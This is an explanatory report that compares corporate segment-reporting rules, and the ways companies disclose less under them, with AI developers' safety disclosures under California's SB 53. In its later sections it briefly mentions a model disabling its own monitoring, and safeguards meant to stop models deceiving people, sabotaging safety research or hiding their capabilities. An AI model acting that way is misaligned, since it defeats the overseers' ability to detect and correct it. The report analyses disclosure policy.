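When a reorganisation changes a company's reported segments, the company must "recast" earlier periods, which means presenting their figures again under the new segments, so that investors can follow each business over time. An article in CFO describes how the glassmaker Apogee Enterprises realigned its segments in 2000 to match its markets. Apogee recast three years of annual figures and added two years of quarterly ones. Its finance chief said this was not especially burdensome.

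Recasting makes the new segments comparable over time, but it doesn't preserve the old ones. The medical equipment company would show last year's profit for laboratory instruments as $15 million instead of $45 million, and would no longer list home tests separately. A careful investor could use last year's report to work out what the company had merged, but could not learn how home tests performed this year.

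A company doesn't have to recast when the figures are unavailable and would cost too much to produce, which may happen after a fundamental reorganisation. FASB's *Segment Reporting (Topic 280) Improvements to Reportable Segment Disclosures* (2023) then requires it to report the current year under both the old and the new segments, unless that is impracticable too. Oddly, investors would see this year's loss on home tests if the medical equipment company reported both sets of figures because it could not recast, but not if it recast everything properly.

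The rule is looser when a company keeps its segments but changes how it measures their profit, for example by charging them a larger share of head-office costs. FASB prefers the company to recast its earlier figures but doesn't require it. The company must explain the change and its effect on segment profit.

### Why standard-setters chose the management approach

One reason for using internal figures was cost, since the decision maker already receives them and the company has little extra to prepare. This also makes it easier to report segments every quarter, which American companies did not have to do under SFAS 14. The IASB acknowledged that segment figures would be most useful if they followed its normal accounting rules, but found that companies could not always produce such figures quickly enough. It concluded that the benefit of timely figures outweighed the disadvantages of using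 internal ones.

FASB also wanted investors to see a company "through the eyes of management", a phrase quoted in Deloitte's *Management Approach to Segment Reporting*. Investors who have the same figures as the managers can better predict what the managers will do. If the chief executive sees the home-test business lose $30 million for a third year, she may well close it, and investors who know about the loss can prepare for that.

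Another advantage is that an auditor can check the division against evidence. Whether the chief executive receives monthly results for scanners and for home tests is mostly a matter of fact, which the company's internal reports can confirm, while it is a matter of opinion whether the two belong to one industry. The check is less clear-cut than it was in 1997, because an executive can now look up almost any figure on a computer, and "regularly" has no definition.

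A 2012 review of SFAS 131 found that investors were generally satisfied with the segment disclosures, though about a third of those who answered its survey were somewhat dissatisfied.

### Objections to the management approach

The standards don't define segment profit, so two similar businesses can report very different figures. Suppose two companies each have a software unit with the same sales and costs. One deducts research spending before judging the unit's performance, and the other treats research as a head-office cost. The second company's unit will look more profitable.

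For this reason, some respondents asked the IASB to define the main terms. The board refused because definitions would take companies time and money and would no longer reflect management's view. Instead, it relied on companies to explain their measures and reconcile them. But the reconciliation covers the total for all segments, so it doesn't show how far any single segment's profit departs from normal accounting.

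Segments are also hard to compare between companies, since competitors may organise themselves differently. According to Bunce, FASB answered that companies may have looked more comparable under SFAS 14 than they really were. This is a fair criticism of the old industry categories, but it doesn't make the new segments easier to compare. Patricia McConnell of the investment bank Bear Stearns called the management approach the best of the possible alternatives, "none of which were very good".

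Changes in segments can make even one company's results hard to compare over time. SBC Communications, a telephone company, changed its segments every year from 1998 to 2000, largely because of mergers. Its Directory segment, which sold advertising in telephone directories, became part of Information and Entertainment in 1999 and a separate segment again in 2000, so an analyst could not easily track directory advertising over the three years.

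Companies objected that the figures would help their competitors. A customer who sees a high profit margin may ask for a discount, and a trade union may ask for higher pay. Private companies and many foreign ones did not have to publish such figures. FASB refused to exempt companies on these grounds, but it dropped some of the disclosures it had first proposed, including research spending by segment, and added the 10% tests.

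### The 2023 amendment and Christine Botosan's dissent

In 2018 FASB considered two ways to get companies to report more segments. One relied on a practical limit of ten segments. The other applied the size tests before any segments were combined, so a company would have to report every large operating segment separately. Companies objected that both would break up natural groups and might leave a large "all other" category of unrelated businesses. FASB decided the costs outweighed the benefits.

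Neither change would have kept home tests in the report, because both began with the operating segments that management had identified. Some members of FASB's investor committee saw this problem and were more concerned about the level at which a company first identifies its segments. FASB chose not to reopen that question, saying that doing so could mean departing from the management approach and might take many more years.

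Instead, FASB required more information about each segment. ASU 2023-07, issued in November 2023, applies to annual reports for financial years that began after 15 December 2023. It mainly requires companies to disclose each segment's significant expenses, if the decision maker regularly receives them and the reported profit measure includes them. Companies must also disclose the decision maker's title and explain how that person or group uses the profit measure. About a third of public companies report only one segment, and the amendment makes clear that they must make all these disclosures too.

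FASB closed some loopholes in advance. If the decision maker receives a segment's revenue and gross margin (revenue minus the direct cost of what it sold), the company must treat the direct cost as if the decision maker had received it too, because anyone can calculate it from those two figures. If the company changes the expense information it gives the decision maker and its significant expenses change as a result, it must recast earlier periods or show both the old and new categories, where practicable.

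Six of the seven board members voted for the amendment. *FASB Publishes New Segment Expense Disclosure Rules for Public Companies* (Lugo, 2023) reports that Christine Botosan, an accounting academic, voted against it. She thought the management approach gave companies too much discretion over what they report, and that companies might restructure their segments or the decision maker's reports to avoid the new disclosures. About half of the companies that FASB's staff consulted early in the project had said the rule would not lead them to disclose additional expenses.

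She was particularly concerned about the choice of profit measure. Suppose the scanner unit has revenue of $500 million, direct costs of $300 million, research costs of $70 million and administrative costs of $50 million. If the company reports the unit's final profit of $80 million, it must disclose all three expenses, provided they are significant and the chief executive regularly receives them. If it reports the gross margin of $200 million instead, the new rule requires it to disclose only the direct costs, even if the chief executive still receives all three, because gross margin doesn't include research or administrative costs.

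The company would have to show that its chief executive uses gross margin to judge the unit. That limits the tactic, but probably not by much, since many executives look at gross margin anyway. The majority replied that nearly all public companies would disclose something new, and that the amendment would give investors the expense information they most wanted without years of further delay.

Botosan would have required companies to disclose every expense item that the decision maker regularly receives, whether or not it was significant or part of the profit measure. This would have stopped companies from hiding expenses by choosing a different measure. Disclosure would still have depended on what reaches the decision maker, so the requirement would not have restored disclosure of the loss on home tests.

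## Have companies used their internal organisation to disclose less?

A company has three ways to tell investors less about a division. It can reorganise, as the medical equipment company did when it put home tests under the head of laboratory instruments. It can keep its organisation and change only the reports that reach the chief operating decision maker, whose view of the company determines its segments. Or it can change neither and, in its published accounts, combine units that the rule requires it to report separately.

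All three result in accounts with fewer segments or fewer figures for each segment, so researchers who see only the accounts struggle to tell them apart. There is good evidence that companies have combined units too freely, and weaker evidence that some keep figures from the decision maker or claim to. None of the studies or cases below shows a company reorganising to disclose less.

### What the switch to SFAS 131 revealed

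When American companies adopted SFAS 131 in 1998, they restated the previous year's segments under the new standard. That year's segments were therefore reported twice, first by the old industry categories and then by the company's internal organisation. Because the business was the same, any difference between the two versions comes from the reporting.

Berger and Hann (2003), in *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring*, collected both the old-standard and new-standard versions of segment reports for 2,999 companies. Under the old standard, 22% of the companies reported more than one segment, and under the new one 40% did. In the new version, 23% reported more segments than before and fewer than 2% reported fewer. IBM went from one segment to seven. Earlier studies with small samples had also found increases. Berger and Hann cite Street, Nichols and Gray (2000), who found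 a significant rise in the number of segments in the first year, but not in the number of figures for each segment. Herrmann and Thomas (2000), with 100 companies, found a rise in both.

Analysts knew some of this information before companies published it, but not all. Berger and Hann put the old and new versions of each company's segments into the same simple model, which forecast sales and earnings from the industries the company was in. They used the gap between the two forecasts to measure what the new segments added. Analysts' own forecasts already leaned towards the new version before publication, but their errors shrank afterwards at companies whose number of segments had changed. Share prices did not fully reflect the information a year before its release, and there was some evidence that investors were less aware of the bad news in it than of the good.

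Companies with several businesses usually trade at a discount to comparable companies with one. Companies that had reported a single segment but now revealed several had a small discount before the change. Afterwards, their discount was slightly larger than the average for companies that had reported several segments all along. Investors had apparently guessed only some of the hidden diversification.

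Some companies' first reports under SFAS 131 showed more money moving between their segments than their old reports had. The larger the difference, the more the company had cut its actual transfers in the year leading up to the new report. Berger and Hann interpret this as a sign of better monitoring, which is plausible because earlier research suggests that conglomerates often move money between their businesses wastefully. It also means that companies may change their operations when they know outsiders will soon see them. Shareholders probably gained in this case, but a disclosure rule could also prompt changes that nobody outside the company would welcome.

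The study is strong evidence that companies had combined units too freely under the old standard. It covers only the switch itself, so it can't show how companies behave once their segments depend on internal organisation. But it supports the management approach, because reporting by internal organisation revealed more than reporting by the industry categories it replaced.

Some companies seem not to have followed it even then. Berger and Hann cite a study by Ettredge, Kwon and Smith (2000), who compared companies' new segments with the rest of their annual reports. In 14% of cases the segments did not match the description of the business at the front of the report, and in 8% they did not match management's commentary on the results. A mismatch doesn't prove a violation, but a reader would reasonably want an explanation.

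### Companies that already reported several segments

Most of the companies that gained segments in 1998 were fairly small and had previously reported only one. In *The Effect of SFAS No. 131 on the Cross-Segment Variability of Profits*, Ettredge, Kwon and colleagues (2006) looked instead at companies that reported several segments both before and after the change. These companies tended to be larger and more complex. Most reported the same number of segments as before or fewer, so judged by the count alone, the new standard did nothing for their investors.

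Ettredge and colleagues therefore measured the range between the profits of a company's segments. If a company merges a very profitable unit with a much less profitable one, or shifts costs between them, its segments will look more alike than they are. After SFAS 131, the range widened and moved closer to the researchers' estimate of the true range, which they based on single-business companies in the same industries. So the companies with several segments disclosed more about the differences between their businesses, even where they reported fewer segments.

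However, the range was narrower at companies that had more to fear from competitors, and this relationship was about as strong after the change as before it. The researchers conclude that managers still had some room to conceal differences, but they could not observe how managers used it. A narrow range might come from merging units, from the way a company charges shared costs to its segments, or from businesses that really earn similar profits. The researchers also estimated the true range from other companies, so the estimate may be wrong for any particular one.

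### Required figures that companies leave out

Cheng and Wang studied the figures that about 2,000 listed American companies gave for each segment in their filings between 2000 and 2020. They checked 17 figures that they count as required, although most are required only if the company's decision maker receives or reviews them. Companies with several segments disclosed 50.1% of these figures on average. They left out total assets 20.5% of the time, capital expenditure 30.7% and income tax 87%.

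The average exaggerates the problem because Cheng and Wang count six measures of segment profit as six required figures, although the rule requires only one. A company that reports only operating profit, as the rule allows, can therefore appear to have omitted five required figures. They report that counting the six as one does not materially change their results, but the rates for single items such as total assets are still a safer guide than the average of "half".

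Cheng and Wang also compare these companies with single-segment companies, which disclosed 98.3% of the required figures. They find it implausible that executives would need only half as many figures per business once they ran several. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because a single-segment company reveals almost nothing extra by reporting these figures. Cheng and Wang acknowledge in a footnote that anyone could work out most of them from the company's totals.

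Cheng and Wang's evidence from share prices is better. When news affects an industry, the shares of a company with several businesses should move as quickly as those of companies with only that business, unless investors lack the figures to judge how the news affects it. For each company with several businesses, Cheng and Wang built a matching portfolio of single-business companies in the same industries. They calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the companies whose matching portfolios had done best in the previous month and betting against those whose portfolios had done worst. If prices adjusted at once, this strategy would earn nothing. It earned 1.08% a month, or nearly 14% a year, among the quarter of companies that disclosed the fewest segment figures, compared with 0.13% a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero, among the quarter that disclosed the most.

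Investors were therefore probably missing something useful. Either executives neglected figures they should have looked at, or they used them without disclosing them. Cheng and Wang tried to tell which explanation was right by looking at companies with very capable managers, attentive boards or few secrets to protect, and found no significant delay in any of these groups. They take this as support for the management approach when companies apply it properly. But each group was only about a tenth of the sample, and a real effect can easily miss statistical significance in a small group. They also had no access to the internal reports, so the study can't show that any company kept a figure from its chief executive to avoid publishing it.

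When FASB codified the standard in 2009, it added that a company giving no asset figures for a segment must say so and explain why. Companies with several segments afterwards disclosed 54% of the required figures, up from 44.5%. But disclosure of total assets, which portfolio managers and analysts rank as the most useful figure for a segment, fell by about 5%. The new requirement may have shown companies that they could leave out asset figures if they gave a reason. In 2017 Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave no asset figures for its segments and explained that its decision maker did not use them.

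### PACCAR: one division in the accounts, two in the boardroom

PACCAR makes trucks and sells spare parts for them. From at least 2008 until late 2012, it reported trucks and parts as one segment. The SEC (2013) sued the company in June 2013, alleging that it should have reported parts as a separate segment.

According to the complaint, PACCAR ran the parts business as a separate division, with its own management team and headquarters building. The company's 2009 report showed a pre-tax profit of $68 million for trucks and other businesses, including parts. Internal documents sent to senior executives split this into a profit of $542 million from parts and a loss of $474 million from everything else. The true gap was probably smaller, because PACCAR charged many shared costs to trucks rather than parts. Even so, investors would have wanted to know that profits from parts were covering losses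 on trucks. The SEC stressed when it announced the case that this happened during the financial crisis.

From 2009, PACCAR published the revenue and gross margin of its parts business, so investors could see that parts were more profitable than trucks. It did not report the pre-tax profit of each business separately.

PACCAR reported together two units that the rule required it to separate. It did not reorganise, and by the SEC's account it did not filter what its decision maker saw, since he reviewed the results of the parts business every month. In its complaint, the SEC blamed weak internal controls and did not allege fraud. PACCAR had a policy on segment reporting but had not documented how it applied the policy to parts.

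In May 2009, SEC staff sent PACCAR the first of a series of letters that covered segments among other subjects. The company began to report its parts business separately in February 2013, almost four years later. It agreed to pay $225,000 without admitting or denying the charges, which also covered its reporting of bad loans, according to Transport Topics' *Paccar to Pay $225,000 Accounting Fine, SEC Says*. Its finance chief pointed out that its net profit had not changed, but the segment rule exists because a correct total can hide a loss in one segment.

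### YouTube: what Larry Page did not receive

In July 2017 SEC staff asked Alphabet whether YouTube and the Google Play store were operating segments that it had combined into its Google segment. If they were, Alphabet would have had to show that the combined businesses were economically similar.

Alphabet (2017) replied that Google's products were not operating segments, so the similarity test did not apply. Its decision maker, chief executive Larry Page, reviewed Google's results as a whole. Sundar Pichai, who ran Google, divided money among its products.

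In September, the SEC (2017) wrote that its staff were still evaluating the answer. In a letter on 16 October, Alphabet disclosed that Page and the board received YouTube's revenue every quarter. The staff then asked whether Page and the board also received YouTube's profits or expenses. On 15 December, Alphabet answered that no regular report to Page or the board contained this information for any Google product, while Pichai received operating results for each product area every quarter.

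The company thus routinely calculated YouTube's profit, but reported it no higher than the level below Page. The staff noticed that Google made up nearly all of Alphabet, and asked why Pichai was not part of the decision-making function. If he had been, the product results he received would have counted in identifying segments, and YouTube might well have become one. Alphabet replied that he had no say over "Other Bets", the group in which it reports its other businesses, including the self-driving car company Waymo.

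If Alphabet described its reports accurately, its position fits the standard. The structure dates from a reorganisation in October 2015, which the company says let it manage Google separately from unrelated businesses. Nothing in the letters suggests that anyone designed it to keep YouTube's profits private, although the accounts would look the same to an outsider if someone had.

Two years later the staff relied on a different rule, which requires a company to discuss the parts of its business that are material to understanding its results, whether or not the chief executive receives separate reports on them. In October 2019 the SEC (2019) asked Alphabet to discuss YouTube, mobile search and desktop search separately in its commentary on its results, because they had different growth rates and margins. On 20 December Alphabet agreed to publish YouTube's advertising revenue, as Paresh Dave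 reported for Reuters, though it maintained that its advertising business had not changed significantly. Page had been receiving YouTube's revenue figure all along. Alphabet did not promise to publish YouTube's profit.

### How SEC staff test a company's claim

Outsiders cannot easily disprove a company's statement about what its chief executive reviews, so SEC staff ask about other things that should be consistent with it.

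| What staff examine | PACCAR's parts business | YouTube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation chart | A separate division with its own management team | Its head used the title of chief executive but reported to Pichai |
| Regular reports to the decision maker | Monthly results, including a profit figure by region | Quarterly revenue, without profit or expenses |
| Budgets | The decision maker helped to approve its annual capital budget | Page approved the budget for Google as a whole |
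| Pay | Not mentioned in the complaint | Pichai's pay was not directly tied to any one product |
| Board papers | Slides headed "Earnings by Segment" showed trucks, parts and finance separately | Planned results by product area, in January 2017 only |

These questions work because companies need budgets, bonuses and board papers for other purposes. A chief executive who sets a division's budget and pays its manager according to its profit can hardly claim not to follow its results. To filter the reports thoroughly enough to support a false claim, the company would have to change all of these arrangements. That would really change how the company works, and its chief executive would lose useful information about the division.

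Much depends on what counts as reviewing results "regularly". In January 2017 Alphabet's board received papers with planned operating results for each Google product area, which Page had seen beforehand. Alphabet argued that this happened once a year, for information, and after Page had approved Google's plan. Cheng and Wang quote guidance from the accounting firm Deloitte that for most companies a regular review would happen at least every quarter. An annual review doesn't meet that standard, even if the executive reads the figures closely.

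The SEC investigated PACCAR and could cite internal documents in its complaint, whereas Alphabet described its own reports in correspondence. A well-advised company can prepare consistent answers to letters, so review by letter probably catches careless companies more often than those determined to disclose less.

### Which behaviour the evidence supports

The strongest evidence is that companies combined units too freely. The segments restated in 1998 show that hundreds of companies did this under the old standard. PACCAR is a detailed example under the new standard, although no court tested the SEC's allegations at trial.

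The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that companies change only the reports. The figures may be missing from Cheng and Wang's sample because executives avoided receiving them on paper or received them and denied it, or because busy executives left the details to their division heads. According to Alphabet's letters, the detailed figures did not reach the decision maker, but a large company might be run that way for good reasons.

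There is no evidence that any company has actually reorganised to avoid disclosure, partly because researchers were not looking for it. They compared published reports with each other, with share prices or with other companies, and none of these comparisons shows why a company moved a division. Bens, Berger and Monahan (2011) compared confidential company data with reported segments. This method can show that a company combined units in its reports, but not that it reorganised them to avoid disclosure.

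Real reorganisations may also be a rare way to disclose less because moving a division disrupts its staff's work and may put the wrong manager in charge. Removing a page from a monthly report takes almost no effort, so a company that only wanted to publish less would normally do that instead.

Alphabet's reported figures changed after a real reorganisation in 2023, when it moved DeepMind, its AI laboratory, out of the reporting segment called Other Bets. The segment's total no longer included DeepMind's costs, so it changed even though the remaining businesses operated as before. There is no sign that Alphabet made the move to hide anything. Investors did not lose a separate figure for DeepMind, because Alphabet had only ever reported a combined total for Other Bets.

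### Competitors or poor results

In 1996, FASB received 220 letters about its draft of the new standard, and most of the managers who wrote opposed the management approach, saying they feared it would help competitors. Matrix Service Company, quoted by Ettredge and colleagues, warned that the draft would "virtually disclose our entire pricing structure to our competition".

Companies behave as if they believe disclosure can help their competitors. Ettredge and colleagues cite Harris (1998), who found that companies were less likely to report a business separately if it was in an industry with little competition, where high profits might attract new rivals. They also cite their own finding that shares in the companies most exposed to competitive harm fell on days when news of the coming standard appeared, evidently because investors expected the disclosures to harm those companies.

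It is less clear that the harm occurred. In a second paper from 2003, which Ettredge and colleagues describe, Berger and Hann found that the companies hiding the most before 1998 had unusually high profits to protect. They found only weak evidence that these companies' profits declined after the new standard exposed them. The study may have ended before competitors had time to react, or the new segments may have revealed little about profits.

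The less flattering explanation is that managers withhold figures to hide poor results or wasted money from the company's owners. Economists call the losses from conflicts of interest between managers and owners "agency costs". This explanation fits the growing discount on companies that had hidden their diversification, and the evidence that investors had been less aware of the bad news than of the good. Cheng and Wang cite several studies, including Bens, Berger and Monahan's and a later one by Berger and Hann (2007), as evidence that agency costs can lead companies to report fewer segments.

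The two motives are hard to separate because a single combined figure can hide information from both competitors and shareholders. PACCAR's $68 million figure hid the pre-tax profit on parts, which might have interested rival parts makers, and the loss on trucks, which would have worried shareholders. The complaint attributes neither motive to the company. Overall, fear of competitors seems to explain fairly well which companies withhold information, but it is a poor justification for letting them do so, because the evidence that disclosure causes actual harm is weak.

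The motive to hide poor results applies more directly to safety information. If a model gives testers expert help with a weapon, or disables its own monitoring, the developer has much the same reason to keep quiet as a manager with a loss-making division. Publishing the result could drive away customers and attract an investigation.

The argument about competitors applies only partly to AI safety disclosure. A rival that learns a company's profit margin knows which market to enter and what price to undercut. It gains much less from learning that another company's model failed a safety test. Results that reveal a new capability are more sensitive, but the state laws already let developers redact trade secrets.

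The need for outside financing is also a weaker incentive for safety disclosure than for financial disclosure. Ettredge and colleagues found that companies depending more on outside financing disclosed more about the differences between their segments after 1998, presumably because investors pay more for shares they understand. AI developers need a great deal of outside money, but investors in a private company can ask for safety results in confidence, and a company that shares them this way has little financial reason to publish them.

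The need to keep information from competitors is least convincing as a reason for leaving it out of a document they can't read. For example, a developer that left a bad result out of the confidential summary of internal-use risks it sends to California's Office of Emergency Services could hardly claim that it was protecting itself from a rival.

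## Can a developer report less by rewriting its own safety framework?

A frontier developer in California writes the safety framework that determines much of what it must report, so it can report less by rewriting that framework. This is easier than what a listed company must do to tell investors less about a division, which is to change the information its chief executive sees or break the segment rule.

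SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, but lets the developer amend that framework at any time without anyone's approval. A developer can therefore do and report less by promising less in its framework. The framework must still cover every subject the statute requires, but the statute does little to prevent a developer from writing about those subjects vaguely.

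### Why it pays to promise less

Suppose a framework promises that the company will test every new model's ability to break into a well-defended computer network. That sentence has several legal effects:

- The company must run the test, and California can seek a penalty if it doesn't.
- It must summarise the test and the result in its report on each new model.
- It must not mislead anyone about whether it ran the test.
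- Employees in California who tell the authorities or a manager that it skipped the test have legal protection against retaliation, as Kodama and Chen explain.

If the company deletes the sentence, all these effects disappear. The company would probably keep testing, because it needs to know what its models can do, but it would no longer have to publish the results.

The lawyers Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) conclude in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that plain, nontechnical language is safer in public statements. They discuss a case in which investors sued General Motors and its self-driving company Cruise after a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Executives had described the cars both as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4 autonomy". In March 2025, a federal court in Michigan held that investors could sue over "Level 4", because an engineering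 standard defines it, but not over "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. The same reasoning applies to safety frameworks, although the paper is not about them.

### What an amendment cannot do

A developer can't delete any of the ten topics that SB 53 requires, because the Attorney General could sue it for publishing a framework that doesn't comply. It may still narrow a topic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 as its framework under SB 53, applies its risk processes to released models. It applies them to internal models only "in some cases", and only to the risk that a model gets around its overseers. SB 53 lists that risk as one example, but requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use in general. If an employee misused an internal model to design a biological weapon, the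 danger would seem to fall under the statute's topic but outside OpenAI's wording. Other parts of the document, such as its controls on access to models, may cover some of this danger.

After materially changing its framework, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The statute doesn't define a material change, and it doesn't clearly require the developer to publish the change before acting on it. A company might drop a test on 1 March, release a model the next day and publish the new framework on 31 March, after customers had used the model for four weeks. The Attorney General could argue that a company must follow the version on its website until it posts a new one. This is probably the better reading, since the statute requires the developer to comply with the framework it publishes. A rule that no amendment takes effect before publication would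 remove the doubt.

No agency decides whether a developer's reasons for changing its framework are good enough, but they must be honest, because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company could face a penalty if it wrote that it had dropped a test because better ones existed, while internal messages showed that its next model was about to fail that test. A careful company would give a true but unhelpful reason, such as wanting a shorter document.

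The annual review is also a weak limit, because the developer must update its framework "as appropriate", which could mean weakening it or leaving it unchanged. But an amendment should not excuse an earlier breach, so a developer that skipped a promised test in March would remain liable even if it deleted the promise in April.

### One commitment in two wordings

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers developers sample wording, which METR does not present as a recommendation. One passage sets a measurable threshold for hacking, which a model reaches if it can solve, with 50% reliability, problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the company must arrange to check the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced hacking abilities.

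A general version of this commitment might read, "We assess our models' hacking abilities and apply appropriate safeguards." The table compares what each wording requires.

| | Measurable threshold | General intention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | The company must give the model hacking problems and know how long experts take to solve them | The company must make some kind of assessment, which could be a discussion among its staff |
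| When safeguards become compulsory | When the model reaches the eight-hour mark | When the company considers them appropriate |
| Which safeguards | Identity checks on users of advanced hacking abilities | Whichever the company considers appropriate |
| What the report on the model must summarise | The test, its result and any identity checks | The assessment and the company's conclusion |
| What would clearly be a violation | Skipping the test, or releasing a model above the mark without identity checks | Making no assessment at all |

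If a model could reliably solve only six-hour problems, neither wording would require identity checks. Under the first wording, the public would probably learn how close the model had come to the threshold, but under the second, the company could truthfully report that it had assessed the risk and found its safeguards appropriate.

A company could set a measurable threshold too high, for example at eighty hours instead of eight, but outsiders can at least criticise a published number. Testers can also lower a model's score by giving it poor tools or too few attempts. METR's wording therefore refers to an "elicited" model, meaning one whose testers have tried to bring out its full ability.

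Real frameworks mostly lie between the two wordings. OpenAI's second cyber tier, for instance, covers a model that gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift". The definition includes examples but no figure, and the company decides whether a model has reached a tier by "holistic judgment". But the framework also contains some promises that an investigator could check. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. If it had no such document for a released model, it would have broken its framework.

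METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but only xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. Microsoft said its qualitative thresholds were more flexible while the understanding of AI risk was still developing. All twelve frameworks included provisions for updates.

### Where a regulator can object to a weak framework

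New York's RAISE Act has the same annual review and 30-day rule as SB 53, according to Pao and colleagues. Because New York also expects more detail, a company that replaced a described test with "appropriate testing" might have to defend the new wording in court, or under any rules the state's new office makes.

The EU has more power than California to reject a framework for its content. Signatories of the Code of Practice commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Measure 4.1, as reproduced by METR, requires them to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one for each risk that the model has not yet reached. The AI Office could object that a company's tiers are not measurable even if the company had kept every promise in its framework. In California, a weak framework that covers all ten topics probably complies.

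The AI Office also sees more than the public does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its full framework for California, but only a public summary of its EU framework. The Commission's enforcement powers are so new that it is unclear how strictly it will interpret words like "measurable" and "state-of-the-art".

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The rewrite separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company explained that it had tried to cover both in earlier versions, and that capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected.

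Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported a more controversial change. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under version 3.0 it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The news site Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

A pledge with that exception is weakest when several companies are similarly advanced, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners. But a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on, and it might leave the least careful of them in the lead. OpenAI had already adopted a similar exception. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had released a similar one.

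Version 3.0 removed commitments, but it also introduced a public roadmap of goals for security, safeguards and other subjects. Anthropic grades itself against these goals, and the new version has a section on external review. The roadmap still binds Anthropic less than the old pledge did, because a company can miss a goal without breaking a promise.

Dropping the pledge may not have changed Anthropic's legal duties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as "voluntary". For SB 53, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. A later edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* says Anthropic has two documents because it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures and will deal with further legal requirements elsewhere.

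A good argument for this arrangement is that cautious companies would make fewer voluntary promises if each one carried a possible fine. But it also lets a company put its most demanding promises in the voluntary document and later withdraw them without having to explain why to the state.

A court might not accept the distinction. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition. The Attorney General could argue that a developer must comply with any such document it publishes. Anthropic could answer that the statute requires one framework and that the company has identified which document that is. The ban on misleading statements applies to both documents, so Anthropic could not claim to follow a voluntary policy it was ignoring.

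Anthropic has kept revising the policy. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions before 3.0 and four more between April and July 2026. Anyone tracing a single promise from the beginning would have to compare nine versions, including 3.0.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In the model's system card, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

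The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

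OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

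Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. This point is persuasive even if OpenAI's reading is correct, since the company could have amended its framework first and given its reasons.

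OpenAI's reading also makes the safeguard easier to avoid. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) placed long-range autonomy among OpenAI's "research categories", for which the company was still developing advanced tests. On that reading, the safeguard depended on a capability that OpenAI could not yet measure well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, had already praised its clearer structure but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

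The case shows that a company may be able to reinterpret its framework instead of amending it. An amendment requires a new version and a justification if the change is material, but SB 53 has no procedure for a change of interpretation. Courts must construe the act's own terms liberally, but the act has no rule for construing a developer's framework. If a court rejected OpenAI's reading, good faith might protect the company against a claim that it had made misleading statements, but would not protect it against a claim that it had failed to follow its framework, because the good-faith exception covers only statements.

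No official finding on the allegation is publicly known. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. CBS News reported that the office's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on nuisance and unfair competition law. After that attack, safety experts again questioned whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard, according to Fortune (2026).

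### OpenAI's later revisions

OpenAI introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, less than four months after the dispute began. OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has one document for the law and another for its wider policy.

The new document's section on safety mitigations has no equivalent of the disputed clause. OpenAI commits to "appropriate" measures, and to not releasing a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. If it had released GPT-5.3-Codex under this framework, The Midas Project would have had to argue that the model's safeguards were inappropriate or its risks unacceptable, which is much harder than arguing that a specific safeguard was missing. OpenAI said it wrote the new framework to explain how it meets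 its legal duties in California and the EU, and there is no evidence that the dispute prompted the change.

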